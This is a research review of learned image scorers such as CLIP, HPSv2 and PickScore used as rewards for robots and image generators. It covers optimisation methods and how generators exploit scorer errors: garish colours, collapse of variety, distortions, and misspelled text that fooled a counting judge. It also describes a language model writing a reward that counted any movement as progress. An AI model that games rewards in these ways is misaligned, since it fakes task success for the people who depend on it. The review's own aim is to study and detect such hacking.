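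Much of an image embedding has nothing to do with the pose, so the researchers also tried a version with a second, neutral prompt, "a humanoid robot". Let g and b be the text embeddings of the task and of this baseline prompt, let s now stand for the image embedding, and let L be the line through b and g. All three vectors have length 1. The reward becomes

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L(s) + (1 − α) s − g‖²

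where proj_L(s) is the point on L closest to s. With α = 0 this is the plain cosine again, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 s·g for vectors of length 1. With α = 1 only the position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts. Intermediate values mostly agreed best with human labels of which pictures showed kneeling.

Even without the projection, the robot learned five of eight poses with 100% success: kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raised arms and the splits. It put its hands on its hips successfully in 64% of episodes, but never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. One of the researchers judged the episodes, counting each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. The robot may be unable to stand on one leg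 because its feet are round.

The successes depended on the size of the encoder and on how the simulation was rendered. Kneeling required the largest CLIP-type encoder then available to the public, and the success rate with each of three smaller ones was 0%. The researchers say the same was true of the other poses they picture, but they report the comparison only for kneeling. The reward's agreement with human labels improved smoothly with encoder size, so it didn't show at which size success would jump from 0% to 100%. The robot knelt in 36% of episodes with the original textures, 91% with more realistic ones, and 100% when the camera was also better positioned.

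*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reported similarly good results. The reward is 1 if the picture fits the goal clearly better than it fits a set of other goals, and 0 otherwise. In a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone, the agents' actual performance improved as their CLIP reward rose, and the team saw no reward hacking within its training budget. The wording of the goal made a large difference. "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because captions describe what a picture shows, not what someone should do.

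Later results were worse. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a similarity reward alone solved none of ten robot-arm tasks. In the door-opening task, the gripper moved to where it would be once the door was open, without touching the handle. Adding the similarity to a plain reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise gave an average success rate of 38% with CLIP and 28% with LIV, a similar model made for robotics, against 37% for the plain reward alone. The researchers raised the 38% to 70% by training small networks on top of CLIP's embeddings to rank pictures from successful attempts above pictures from failures, and by letting a second agent, trained on the plain reward, take turns controlling the robot.

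In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an agent correct rewards, then either removed some or added small rewards in the wrong places, to see which error did more harm. The misplaced rewards did more harm. Similarity rewards produced many of these. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents were rewarded even for falling off cliffs. Across three games, agents with similarity rewards scored on average 41% to 49% lower than an agent rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar situations. They also scored lower than an agent with no extra reward. The researchers' remedy gives a reward only once, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and a smaller one for instructions that seem to be fulfilled suspiciously often. Combined with the exploration reward, it clearly beat exploration alone in *Montezuma's Revenge* but scored well below it in Crafter, a survival game.

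Researchers still use CLIP in this role because it is fast. *Reward-Zero* (2026) reports that CLIP takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, compared with 2 seconds for a generative model that captions the frame, so CLIP can supply a reward at every step. Generative models also produce false positives. *D&A* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.3 to reward a robot for "unfolding the shirt" in a video where the robot was folding one. The model wrote a program that rewarded pixel changes between frames, so any movement counted as progress.

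### How far a generator should move

Current image generators start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps. For any prompt a generator can produce an enormous number of images, each with its own probability, and optimising against a scorer moves probability towards the images with high scores. Researchers usually write the goal as a reward minus a KL penalty:

maximise E_π[r(x, c)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

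Here c is the prompt, x an image, r the score, π₀ the base model and π the optimised generator. E_π is the average over images that π produces. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log [π(x|c) / π₀(x|c)] over the same images. It is 0 when the two generators are identical and grows as π produces more of the images that π₀ rarely produces. The number β sets how strongly moving away from the base model is penalised.

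This problem has an exact solution:

π*(x|c) = π₀(x|c) exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all images, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the solution. Some papers write the exponent as β × r or λ × r, where a larger number means stronger optimisation, so a value copied from one convention into the other will have the opposite effect.

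Even with the penalty, the exponential can turn small scoring errors into large changes in probability. Suppose a scorer error gives one in a thousand of the base model's images a score 0.05 higher than the rest, which all score the same. At β = 0.01, the probability of these images relative to the others grows by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. Their share of the output rises from 0.1% to 0.148 / (0.999 + 0.148), or about 13%.

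| β | Factor exp(0.05/β) | Share of exploitative images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.005 | 22,026 | 96% |

Halving β squares the factor, so the change is sudden. Someone who inspects a few images at β = 0.01 sees mostly genuine ones and may decide to optimise a little further. The average score keeps rising, as it would if the images were improving.

The right β also depends on the scale of the score. Multiplying a score by 100, as some papers do with HPSv2, makes the penalty a hundred times weaker relative to the reward unless β grows by the same factor.

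### Methods that leave the generator unchanged

No practical method reaches π* exactly. The methods differ in what the scorer has to supply and in what they change:

| Method | What the scorer supplies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Scores of finished images | Only the choice of image |
| Optimising the starting noise | Gradients | The noise for one image |
| Guidance during sampling | Usually gradients | The path from noise to image |
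| Gradients through the scorer | Gradients | The generator's weights |
| Policy gradients | Scores of finished images | The generator's weights |

A gradient here lists, for each pixel, how much the score would rise if that pixel changed slightly. Computing it requires the scorer's weights, so methods that need gradients can't use an externally hosted scorer that returns only a score.

Best-of-n generates n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It is the gentlest of these methods, because no image can become more than n times as likely as it was. In the example above, the chance that an image of the exploitative kind is selected is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6% for n = 16. It would take about 140 images per prompt to reach the 13% that β = 0.01 gives, and about 3,100 to reach the 96% that β = 0.005 gives. The compute needed to generate so many images therefore helps limit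 exploitation. The KL divergence from the base model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for 16 images and 4.5 for 256.

Optimising the starting noise replaces this blind search with one guided by the scorer's gradient. *ReNO* (2024) does this with generators that need only one step from noise to image and a scorer such as ImageReward. It generates an image, uses the gradient to change the noise in a way that should raise the score, and repeats this 10 to 50 times, which takes 20 to 50 seconds per image. Scores on two tests of prompt-following rose by more than 20% in some cases. The generator's weights don't change, so an exploit found for one image doesn't carry over to the next, although the method can still shift the demographics of the people it depicts. The optimisation pressure on each image can be high, because the gradient leads towards exploits that best-of-n would find only if the base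 model happened to produce them.

Guidance applies the gradient at every step from noise to image. At each step, the sampler predicts the finished image from the partly denoised one and adjusts the process to raise the predicted image's score. In theory this can produce exactly π*, but each adjustment would have to account for all the images that could still result, weighted by the exponential of their scores. Practical methods use only one or a few predictions of the finished image.

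In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) calculated the error from this shortcut in a case with an exact solution. They replaced images with points drawn from a Gaussian and used a score that falls with the squared distance from a best point. The result depends on x, the guidance strength times the Gaussian's variance. Exact guidance moves the average a fraction 2x/(1 + 2x) of the way to the best point and leaves 1/(1 + 2x) of the variance. The shortcut, which uses a single prediction per step, leaves exp(−2x) of the variance. For x = 1, exact guidance moves the average two thirds of the way and keeps a third of the variance, while the shortcut moves it 8% past the best point and keeps 14% of the variance.

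In this calculation, the images crowd together near the highest score purely because of how the sampler uses the scorer, so a better scorer would not help. The benefit of using more predictions grows slowly, at most with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead propose weakening the guidance early, when the outcome is still uncertain, which requires no extra computation. They tried this with ImageReward on FLUX.1, a widely used generator.

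They also found that practical guidance cannot steer samples toward the better of two very different kinds of image. In a test with two separate clusters, each with a uniform score but one scoring higher, guided samples ended up in the higher-scoring cluster half the time, no better than chance. Picking the best of n guided samples raised this to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 94% for four samples. This is probably part of why people so often combine guidance with best-of-n selection.

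### Methods that retrain the generator

The remaining methods change the generator's weights, so features that score highly spread to every later image, including those for prompts outside the training set. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two routes: differentiating through the sampling process and estimating the direction of improvement from samples.

ReFL and DRaFT, both from 2023, take the first route. They backpropagate the score through the scorer and the image into the generator's weights. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, stops denoising at a randomly chosen late step and scores the image predicted from that step. DRaFT backpropagates through the whole sampling process or, to save memory, only through its last few steps.

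This is fast because each image yields a gradient for every pixel instead of one number. It is also probably the most severe test of a scorer. The gradient reflects any change that raises the score, whether or not a person would see an improvement, and training accumulates these small changes over thousands of images. A faint texture that adds a hundredth to the score would never decide a best-of-16 selection by itself, but gradient training can build it up.

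Policy-gradient methods take the second route and need only the scores. DDPO, also from 2023, treats each denoising step as a decision. It generates a set of images, scores them, and makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The reward can be any function that returns a number, and one of DDPO's first experiments rewarded images for their compressed file size.

These methods learn only from images the generator has produced, so they cannot reward an exploit that never appears. But each update changes what the generator produces next. If every update doubled the odds of the images that exploit the reward in the example, ten updates would raise them from 0.1% of the output to about half. Best-of-n has no such feedback because it always draws from the same base model.

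Most newer work of this type uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method from language-model training. For each prompt it generates a group of images and converts their scores r₁, r₂, ... into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes the steps behind images with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Limiting how much any step's probability can change keeps each update small, but many small updates can still add up to a large change, so a KL penalty is usually added.

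*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to flow models, the type behind most recent generators. A flow model normally has no randomness after the starting noise, so there are no alternative steps to compare. Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at every step and corrects for it so that the distribution of the images stays the same. The KL penalty for a step then becomes a weighted squared difference between the directions in which the trained model and the base model would move the image. To save time, training images are generated in 10 steps instead of the 40 used normally.

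Flow-GRPO's best-known result is a rise from 63% to 95% on GenEval. To compute the reward, an object detector found the objects and supplied their numbers and positions, while CLIP only classified their colours and did not give the whole image a similarity score. With PickScore as the reward, image quality held up on the paper's measures even without a KL penalty, but the images' variety collapsed. Adding the penalty preserved variety but made training take longer.

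*DanceGRPO* (2025) covers both diffusion and flow models, and reports gains of up to 181% over earlier methods on benchmarks that include CLIP score and HPSv2.1. These gains are good evidence that the optimiser works, but much weaker evidence that people would prefer the images. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers on GRPO for generation since mid-2025. Many of them deal with the fact that GRPO gives every denoising step of an image the same advantage, although early steps determine the layout and late steps only the details.

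### Dividing by the spread of a group

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which is harmless when some images are clearly better than others but exaggerates the differences when the images are nearly equal. Four images with HPSv2 scores of 0.26, 0.27, 0.28 and 0.29 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four images with scores of 0.2797, 0.2799, 0.2801 and 0.2803 get exactly the same advantages, although the differences are fifty times smaller, so GRPO pushes equally hard in both cases. With a multiplier of 100, the scores imply odds of 20 to 1 for the best image over the worst in the first group and 1.06 to 1 in the second, which is practically a tie.

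Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this the illusory advantage. They show that the size of an update is inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation, and they blame this for much of the reward hacking in this kind of training. Scores from contrastive models are especially vulnerable because they already fall in a narrow band. Random errors would mostly cancel over many groups, but a consistent one, such as a slight bias towards strong colours, pushes in the same direction every time. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 led to oversaturated images. Scorers built on generative models can have the same problem, and training on one of them, UnifiedReward, pulled the images towards an unnaturally dark style.

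The division also changes the strength of the KL penalty. If the standard deviation in a group is 0.01, normalising multiplies the scores by 100, so a β of 1 on the normalised reward has roughly the effect of a β of 0.01 on the raw score. If the images become more alike and the standard deviation falls to 0.005, the same β has roughly the effect of 0.005. In the earlier example, that change raises the share of exploitative images from 13% to 96%. The equivalence is rough because the spread differs between prompts and an exploitative image in the group widens it. Still, the penalty can weaken during training even if β is fixed, and the β in a GRPO paper is little guide to the right value for a method that uses raw scores.

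Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates. A separate model compares the images of a group in pairs, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. They report better prompt-following and much less reward hacking. It is less clear that the illusory advantage caused the hacking. Four images in a strict order have win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, for which the GRPO formula again gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four nearly identical images therefore still get advantages this large if the comparisons put them in a strict order. The improvement may come mainly from the comparison model, which takes both images as input at once and may judge close pairs better than HPSv2 does.

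### How true quality rises and then falls

All these methods raise the question of when to stop optimising. The best measurements come from language models. To avoid the cost of human ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised text against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true quality.

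True quality first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gains in true quality closely followed

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each method and reward model. Roughly, a reflects how well the proxy works at the start and b how quickly its errors take over. The formula for best-of-n held up well in a real test. Gao and colleagues had settled on it from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

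According to the formulas, best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and loses its entire gain by twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses its entire gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. But it also uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so the wider margin doesn't make it safer, and a KL value that was fine for one method is no guide for another. Larger reward models and more training data both delayed the decline. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its quality peaked at about the same KL divergence.

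Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. If the proxy was trained on M comparisons and the optimised model may move a KL divergence of K from the base model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

Up to about K = log M, more optimisation helps. Beyond that point the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation risks fitting the proxy's errors. The researchers prove this for an idealised case in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. They then tested it using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, although one with log M instead of its square root did nearly as well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy labels.

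If the formula is right, collecting more preferences is a slow way to make a scorer safer to optimise. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. HPSv2 used a little over a third more comparisons than PickScore, a difference that would hardly matter.

Both studies are about text, and both used a model in place of people. Aouad and colleagues also only selected and reweighted existing answers, without training a model on the reward. Image scorers differ in ways that could matter. For example, most of PickScore's abilities probably come from the original CLIP, so the number of comparisons may be a poor measure of what it can support. The same rise followed by a fall very likely applies to image scorers too, because it requires only that the scorer has errors and that the optimiser can reach them, but there is no good reason to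 expect the same constants.

The evidence on the KL penalty conflicts. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping: at a given KL divergence, true quality was the same with or without the penalty. They cautioned that this might depend on their settings. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues report the opposite for images. Training with a penalty eventually reached the same high reward as training without one, and it preserved the quality and variety that the other run lost. The results may differ partly because the teams measured different things. The text experiments gave each answer a single quality score, which cannot show whether all the answers have become alike, and in the image experiments with PickScore as the reward, variety collapsed without the penalty. The image results also rely on automatic measures of quality, including the LAION aesthetic predictor, which uses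 CLIP embeddings and could easily miss a fault that PickScore inherited from CLIP.

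## How image generators exploit the score, and how to detect it

Training a generator against a scorer makes the scorer's errors easy to see, and these errors differ between scorers. Training against HPSv2, for instance, tends to produce garish colours, and training against the aesthetic predictor turns photographs into paintings. Most of these descriptions come from researchers looking at their own models' outputs, so they are less exact than the scores.

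### Colour, light and style

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues introduced DDPO and used the LAION aesthetic predictor as one of their rewards. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on this reward, with 45 animal names as prompts, its output changed from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data are mostly artwork, so the drawings fit what the predictor had learned to score highly, but not what someone who typed "wolf" would expect.

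Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) found in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* that training on HPSv2 with the same prompts made images more colourful and less photorealistic. In a longer run that combined HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, the generator sometimes drew elaborate images for prompts that asked for a simple style. Training on plain CLIP score raised the score, but the images got worse after many steps.

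Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones, and ImageReward to images with overexposed areas. They find that most of this exploitation happens in the last denoising steps, which settle texture and colour. ReFL and the usual form of DRaFT train only on late steps, so they may be especially prone to it. GRPO can also amplify a slight bias in the scores. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) illustrates this with a set of images for one prompt that differ little in CLIP or HPSv2.1 score.

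Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of these leanings in *Follow-Your-Preference*, using inpainting, in which a generator fills a masked region of an existing image. They had a generator fill each region 16 times and used a scorer to pick the best and worst results. They then trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better image of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. They did this with nine scorers and two generators.

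HPSv2 led to bright light, complex compositions and vivid colours, and PickScore to dim light, simple compositions and muted colours. Whether this did harm depended on the generator. BrushNet already produces vibrant images, and training on HPSv2's choices made them too bright, too intricate and unnaturally vivid. FLUX.1 Fill produces plainer images, and the same scorer improved them. GPT-4's average ratings out of 100 on one of the two benchmarks fit this description:

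| Who chose the training pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Average rank across all nine scorers | 82.2 | 84.6 |

The BrushNet results are fairly clear, but the FLUX.1 Fill results differ by little more than a point, and random pairs alone moved the rating by 0.4. However, in the second benchmark, PickScore also leads on BrushNet and HPSv2 leads on FLUX.1 Fill. A scorer's bias can apparently help when it corrects the opposite fault in a generator, so a reward that worked well for one generator may make another worse.

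How these scorers respond to detail is less clear. HPSv2 seems to score detailed images higher in the inpainting study, but Shen, Li and colleagues say that existing reward models favour smooth images with little detail. In Ba and colleagues' earlier tests, HPSv2 also gave slightly lower scores to images with detail that the prompt hadn't mentioned. HPSv2 may respond differently to fine texture than to additional content.

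### Loss of variety

Clark and colleagues saw their animal pictures improve at first and then collapse into near copies of one high-scoring image. They took this as a sign of faults in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that the collapse would happen with any reward. A generator's average score reaches its maximum only when every image has the highest possible score. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, the best strategy is therefore to produce only top-scoring images, however good the scorer is.

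This is correct about the optimum, and it fits one of Clark and colleagues' failed remedies. They applied dropout, which randomly disables part of a network, to the aesthetic predictor, and the images collapsed even at a dropout rate of 95%. But the scorer still affects how much variety is lost. If many very different images tied for the top score, a mild KL penalty would be enough to keep them all. Contrastive scores almost never tie exactly, so one style nearly always scores slightly higher than the rest.

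Images can start to lose variety after a small gain in reward. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until its average aesthetic score had risen from 5.5 to about 6. They then compared the trained models on measures outside the reward, including LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. A lower average LPIPS means less variety.

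| Training method | Aesthetic score | PickScore | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.243 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.239 | 0.601 |
| DenseReward | 6.01 | 21.41 | 0.244 | 0.548 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 21.31 | 0.232 | 0.517 |
| SGPO (Yan and colleagues' own) | 5.97 | 21.56 | 0.244 | 0.653 |

PickScore and CLIP score both rose slightly with DenseReward, while variety fell by 15%. A scorer that rates one image at a time can't measure variety across images, so variety has to be measured separately.

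TDPO did worst on variety here, although Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed it to reduce reward hacking. In their paper, *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, they compared methods at an aesthetic score of about 7. Images from DDPO and another method converged on one style, background and kind of sunlight, while TDPO's images stayed more varied. They judged variety by eye and used other scorers for their numerical test of hacking. In both papers the researchers' own method performed best, which is a reason to repeat such comparisons on one's own generator before relying on them.

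### Ignored prompts and printed words

The aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' images, generators trained on it with earlier methods followed prompts such as "four wolves in the park" less well than generators trained with TDPO.

Even scorers that use the prompt can give it too little weight. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes tuning the sampling settings, not the generator's weights, to raise HPSv3 scores. The scores rose for most settings, but Google's Gemini, used as a separate judge, preferred the tuned images less often. One prompt asked for the look of black-and-white film, and HPSv3 scored a colour image above a black-and-white one. HPSv3 is built on a generative model, so replacing the contrastive encoder doesn't necessarily fix this problem.

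A generator may also add content the prompt didn't ask for. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that training on PickScore may lead to more sexual or otherwise unsafe images, even from innocent prompts, because PickScore's training data came from users who could type any prompt they liked. HPSv2's developers, by contrast, cleaned their data.

In 2023, Black and colleagues rewarded an image generator for drawing the right number of animals. LLaVA, a generative model that answers questions about images, described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The generator learned to exploit this reward by writing text that resembled the right number instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

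This is only indirect evidence about CLIP score, because LLaVA is a multimodal judge rather than a contrastive scorer. But LLaVA uses a CLIP image encoder, and CLIP is known to give written words too much weight. The fault could lie in the encoder, the language model that interprets its output, or both. The exploit worked even when words were misspelled, so a filter that looks for readable words might have missed it.

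### Distorted bodies and objects

Hong and colleagues looked for faults shared by different rewards. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small model that generates an image piece by piece instead of removing noise, for about 3,000 steps. They used four rewards: HPSv2, an object detector, a multimodal judge fine-tuned to check images against prompts, and HPSv2 combined with the detector. Throughout training, they tracked eight measures, most of which were not part of the reward.

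Each reward improved the measures most similar to it and worsened others. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores, but the generator got worse at drawing the right objects and matching the prompt. The images had vibrant backgrounds and far too much colour. Hong and colleagues plot this run only up to step 1,200, because its measures began to collapse soon afterwards.

Training on the detector or the judge had roughly the opposite effect. The images showed the right objects in simple scenes, but their preference and aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, though the images were still oversaturated. PickScore and VQAScore did not improve consistently under any reward.

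Distortions appeared under all four rewards, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To check whether scorers penalise such faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each pairing a clean image with a distorted one for the same prompt. They counted how often each scorer rated the clean image higher, with ties counting as half.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
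|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPSv2's result is consistent with guessing. The aesthetic predictor seems slightly biased towards the distorted images, since guessing would produce a result that bad only about 1% of the time. The detector, the fine-tuned judge and UnifiedReward often gave ties, but about three-quarters of their other answers were right. A tie doesn't push a generator towards either image, while each of HPSv2's 94 mistakes favours the distorted one.

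The two images in a pair can also differ in other ways. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 scored the clean image 0.227 and the distorted one 0.290. With a multiplier of 100, that gap means odds of more than 500 to 1 in favor of the distorted image. But the fine-tuned judge also rated the distorted image as a better match for the prompt, so there may be a legitimate reason for its higher HPSv2 score.

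ArtifactReward, in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It asks Qwen2.5-VL, a generative model, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and computes

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities of the two answers. The researchers left the model's weights alone and improved the question instead. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote it in response to the examples the model had got wrong, and kept the versions that best separated clean from distorted images. This took only about 200 labelled images. The final question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The tuning images came from a narrow source, so the accuracy may be lower on another generator's distortions.

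Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards and trained again, also using the larger Janus-Pro-7B. They measured realism with WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o to rate images.

| Reward | 1B alone | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B alone | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
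| Fine-tuned judge | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case but made images somewhat less beautiful. With HPSv2 on the small model, the aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547, still above the 0.379 measured before training. The gains were much smaller on another benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned models as judges, and the visual quality rating fell slightly for the 7B model with HPSv2 and the detector. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL are both general-purpose multimodal models answering similar questions about realism, so some of the large gain on WISE may come from similarities in how they rate realism.

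In the table, HPSv2 alone raised the small model's realism from 0.355 to 0.452, which doesn't fit the claim that this reward makes images less realistic. On the larger model, Hong and colleagues found that realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475. Perhaps the small model's images were so poor that HPSv2 corrected some serious faults, while the larger model had fewer to correct and mainly picked up the unnatural colours.

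On a third benchmark, a rating of how faithful images are to reality fell slightly for both models (from 0.764 to 0.757 and from 0.869 to 0.854). None of the original rewards raised the ArtifactReward score much during training. These results suggest that HPSv2 mostly fails to remove distortions the generator already produces, which is a less serious fault than encouraging them.

### Why a second CLIP-based scorer is weak evidence

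Researchers often check for reward hacking by training on one scorer and evaluating with another. Clark and colleagues, for example, trained on HPSv2 and evaluated with PickScore. The study by Shen, Li and colleagues is a good test of this practice because it also collected human ratings. They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, using several methods. For each of 500 prompts, five trained annotators then rated the images on a four-level scale.

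| Measure | Before training | ReFL | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (the reward) | 0.289 | 0.298 | 0.297 |
| PickScore | 22.67 | 22.98 | 22.80 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.87 | 5.90 | 6.02 |
| ImageReward | 1.115 | 1.195 | 1.218 |
| GenEval | 0.678 | 0.656 | 0.585 |
| Rated excellent for realism | 8.2% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Rated excellent overall | 5.3% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all rose, but the share of top ratings from people fell from 5.3% to 3.1%. With about 2,500 ratings per model, that is a drop from roughly 130 top ratings to 80. A variant of DRaFT reached similar PickScore and ImageReward values but left the human ratings nearly unchanged, so those two scores didn't show which run had lowered the human ratings. The version that people liked best by far, trained with the researchers' own method, earned the top overall rating 29.4% of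 the time, yet its HPSv2.1 score was 0.289, the same as before training.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose two scorers give an image the scores

s₁ = q + c + e₁
s₂ = q + c + e₂

where q is its true quality, c is an error the scorers share, and e₁ and e₂ are errors of their own. If training on s₁ lowers q by 1 but raises c by 3 and e₁ by 2, then s₁ rises by 4. The second scorer still rises by 2, although the images are worse. Its rise shows only that the gain in s₁ didn't come entirely from e₁. PickScore and HPSv2 both started from CLIP models and learned from choices between generated images, so they probably share many errors.

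A fall in the second score is more informative than a rise, because errors shared by both scorers tend to hide a problem. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP score alone. After 400 steps, CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, while HPSv2 had fallen by 2.8% even though it is also based on CLIP. ICT was likely to agree with CLIP because its training labels came largely from CLIP scores.

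HPSv2's own faults are harder to catch this way. When Shen, Yuan and colleagues trained on more and more pairs chosen by HPSv2, scores from the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward and PickScore all rose, but GPT-4's ratings eventually fell sharply. On 500 pairs of inpainted images, GPT-4 agreed with volunteers 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2. GPT-4 is therefore not a much better judge of ordinary images, and is more likely useful as a check because its weaknesses differ from those of the scorer used in training.

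Using a held-out measure with a different architecture isn't enough, because the measure also has to cover something that training on the reward is likely to damage. In Shen, Li and colleagues' experiment, the score from DeQA, an image-quality scorer built on a generative model, also rose slightly. The GenEval score fell because GenEval uses a detector to check for specific objects, and the training had damaged the generator's ability to produce them.

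### Checking during training

Ba and colleagues warn that a generator is difficult to repair once the damage is obvious, so the checks need to run throughout training. Before training, the developer saves the base model's images for a fixed set of prompts, each with a fixed starting noise, to compare with later output. The prompts should cover the known weak points: counts, positions, hands and tools, written words, and plain or black-and-white styles. Some should ask for people without describing them, because a reward can also change what kinds of people appear.

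The generator remakes a fixed set of images at every checkpoint, and someone compares them side by side with the earlier versions. This makes a gradual shift in colour or style much easier to notice than in single images. Viewing a grid of images for one prompt also helps, because a loss of variety can't be seen in a single image.

The automatic measures should be of different kinds, such as an object detector to check content, a multimodal judge asked specifically about distortions, and LPIPS between images generated from the same prompt to measure variety. None of them should be part of the reward. A judge such as LLaVA can be a useful check until a generator is trained against it, and then it can fail as badly as CLIP.

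Averages can hide a problem that affects only some prompts. When Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward with four prompts, the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 scored images, and they saw significant overoptimisation for that prompt only. To detect such problems, Ba and colleagues propose two measures that compare each image with its counterpart from the base model. The joint domination rate is the share of images that do at least as well on every scorer and better on at least one. The joint collapse rate is the share that do no better on any scorer and worse on at least one. Even their best method reached a joint domination rate of only 48% with two scorers and 17% with four. At least three of those four scorers derive from CLIP, and a more varied set would make the measure more useful.

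People should also compare images from the trained generator and the base model, in random order and without knowing which is which. It is better to ask separately about realism, beauty and the match with the prompt, because these can move in opposite directions. For example, training Janus-Pro-7B with HPSv2 as the reward raised its aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653 while realism fell. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a 57% preference for the trained model could easily be chance. With 1,000, the margin is about 3 points.

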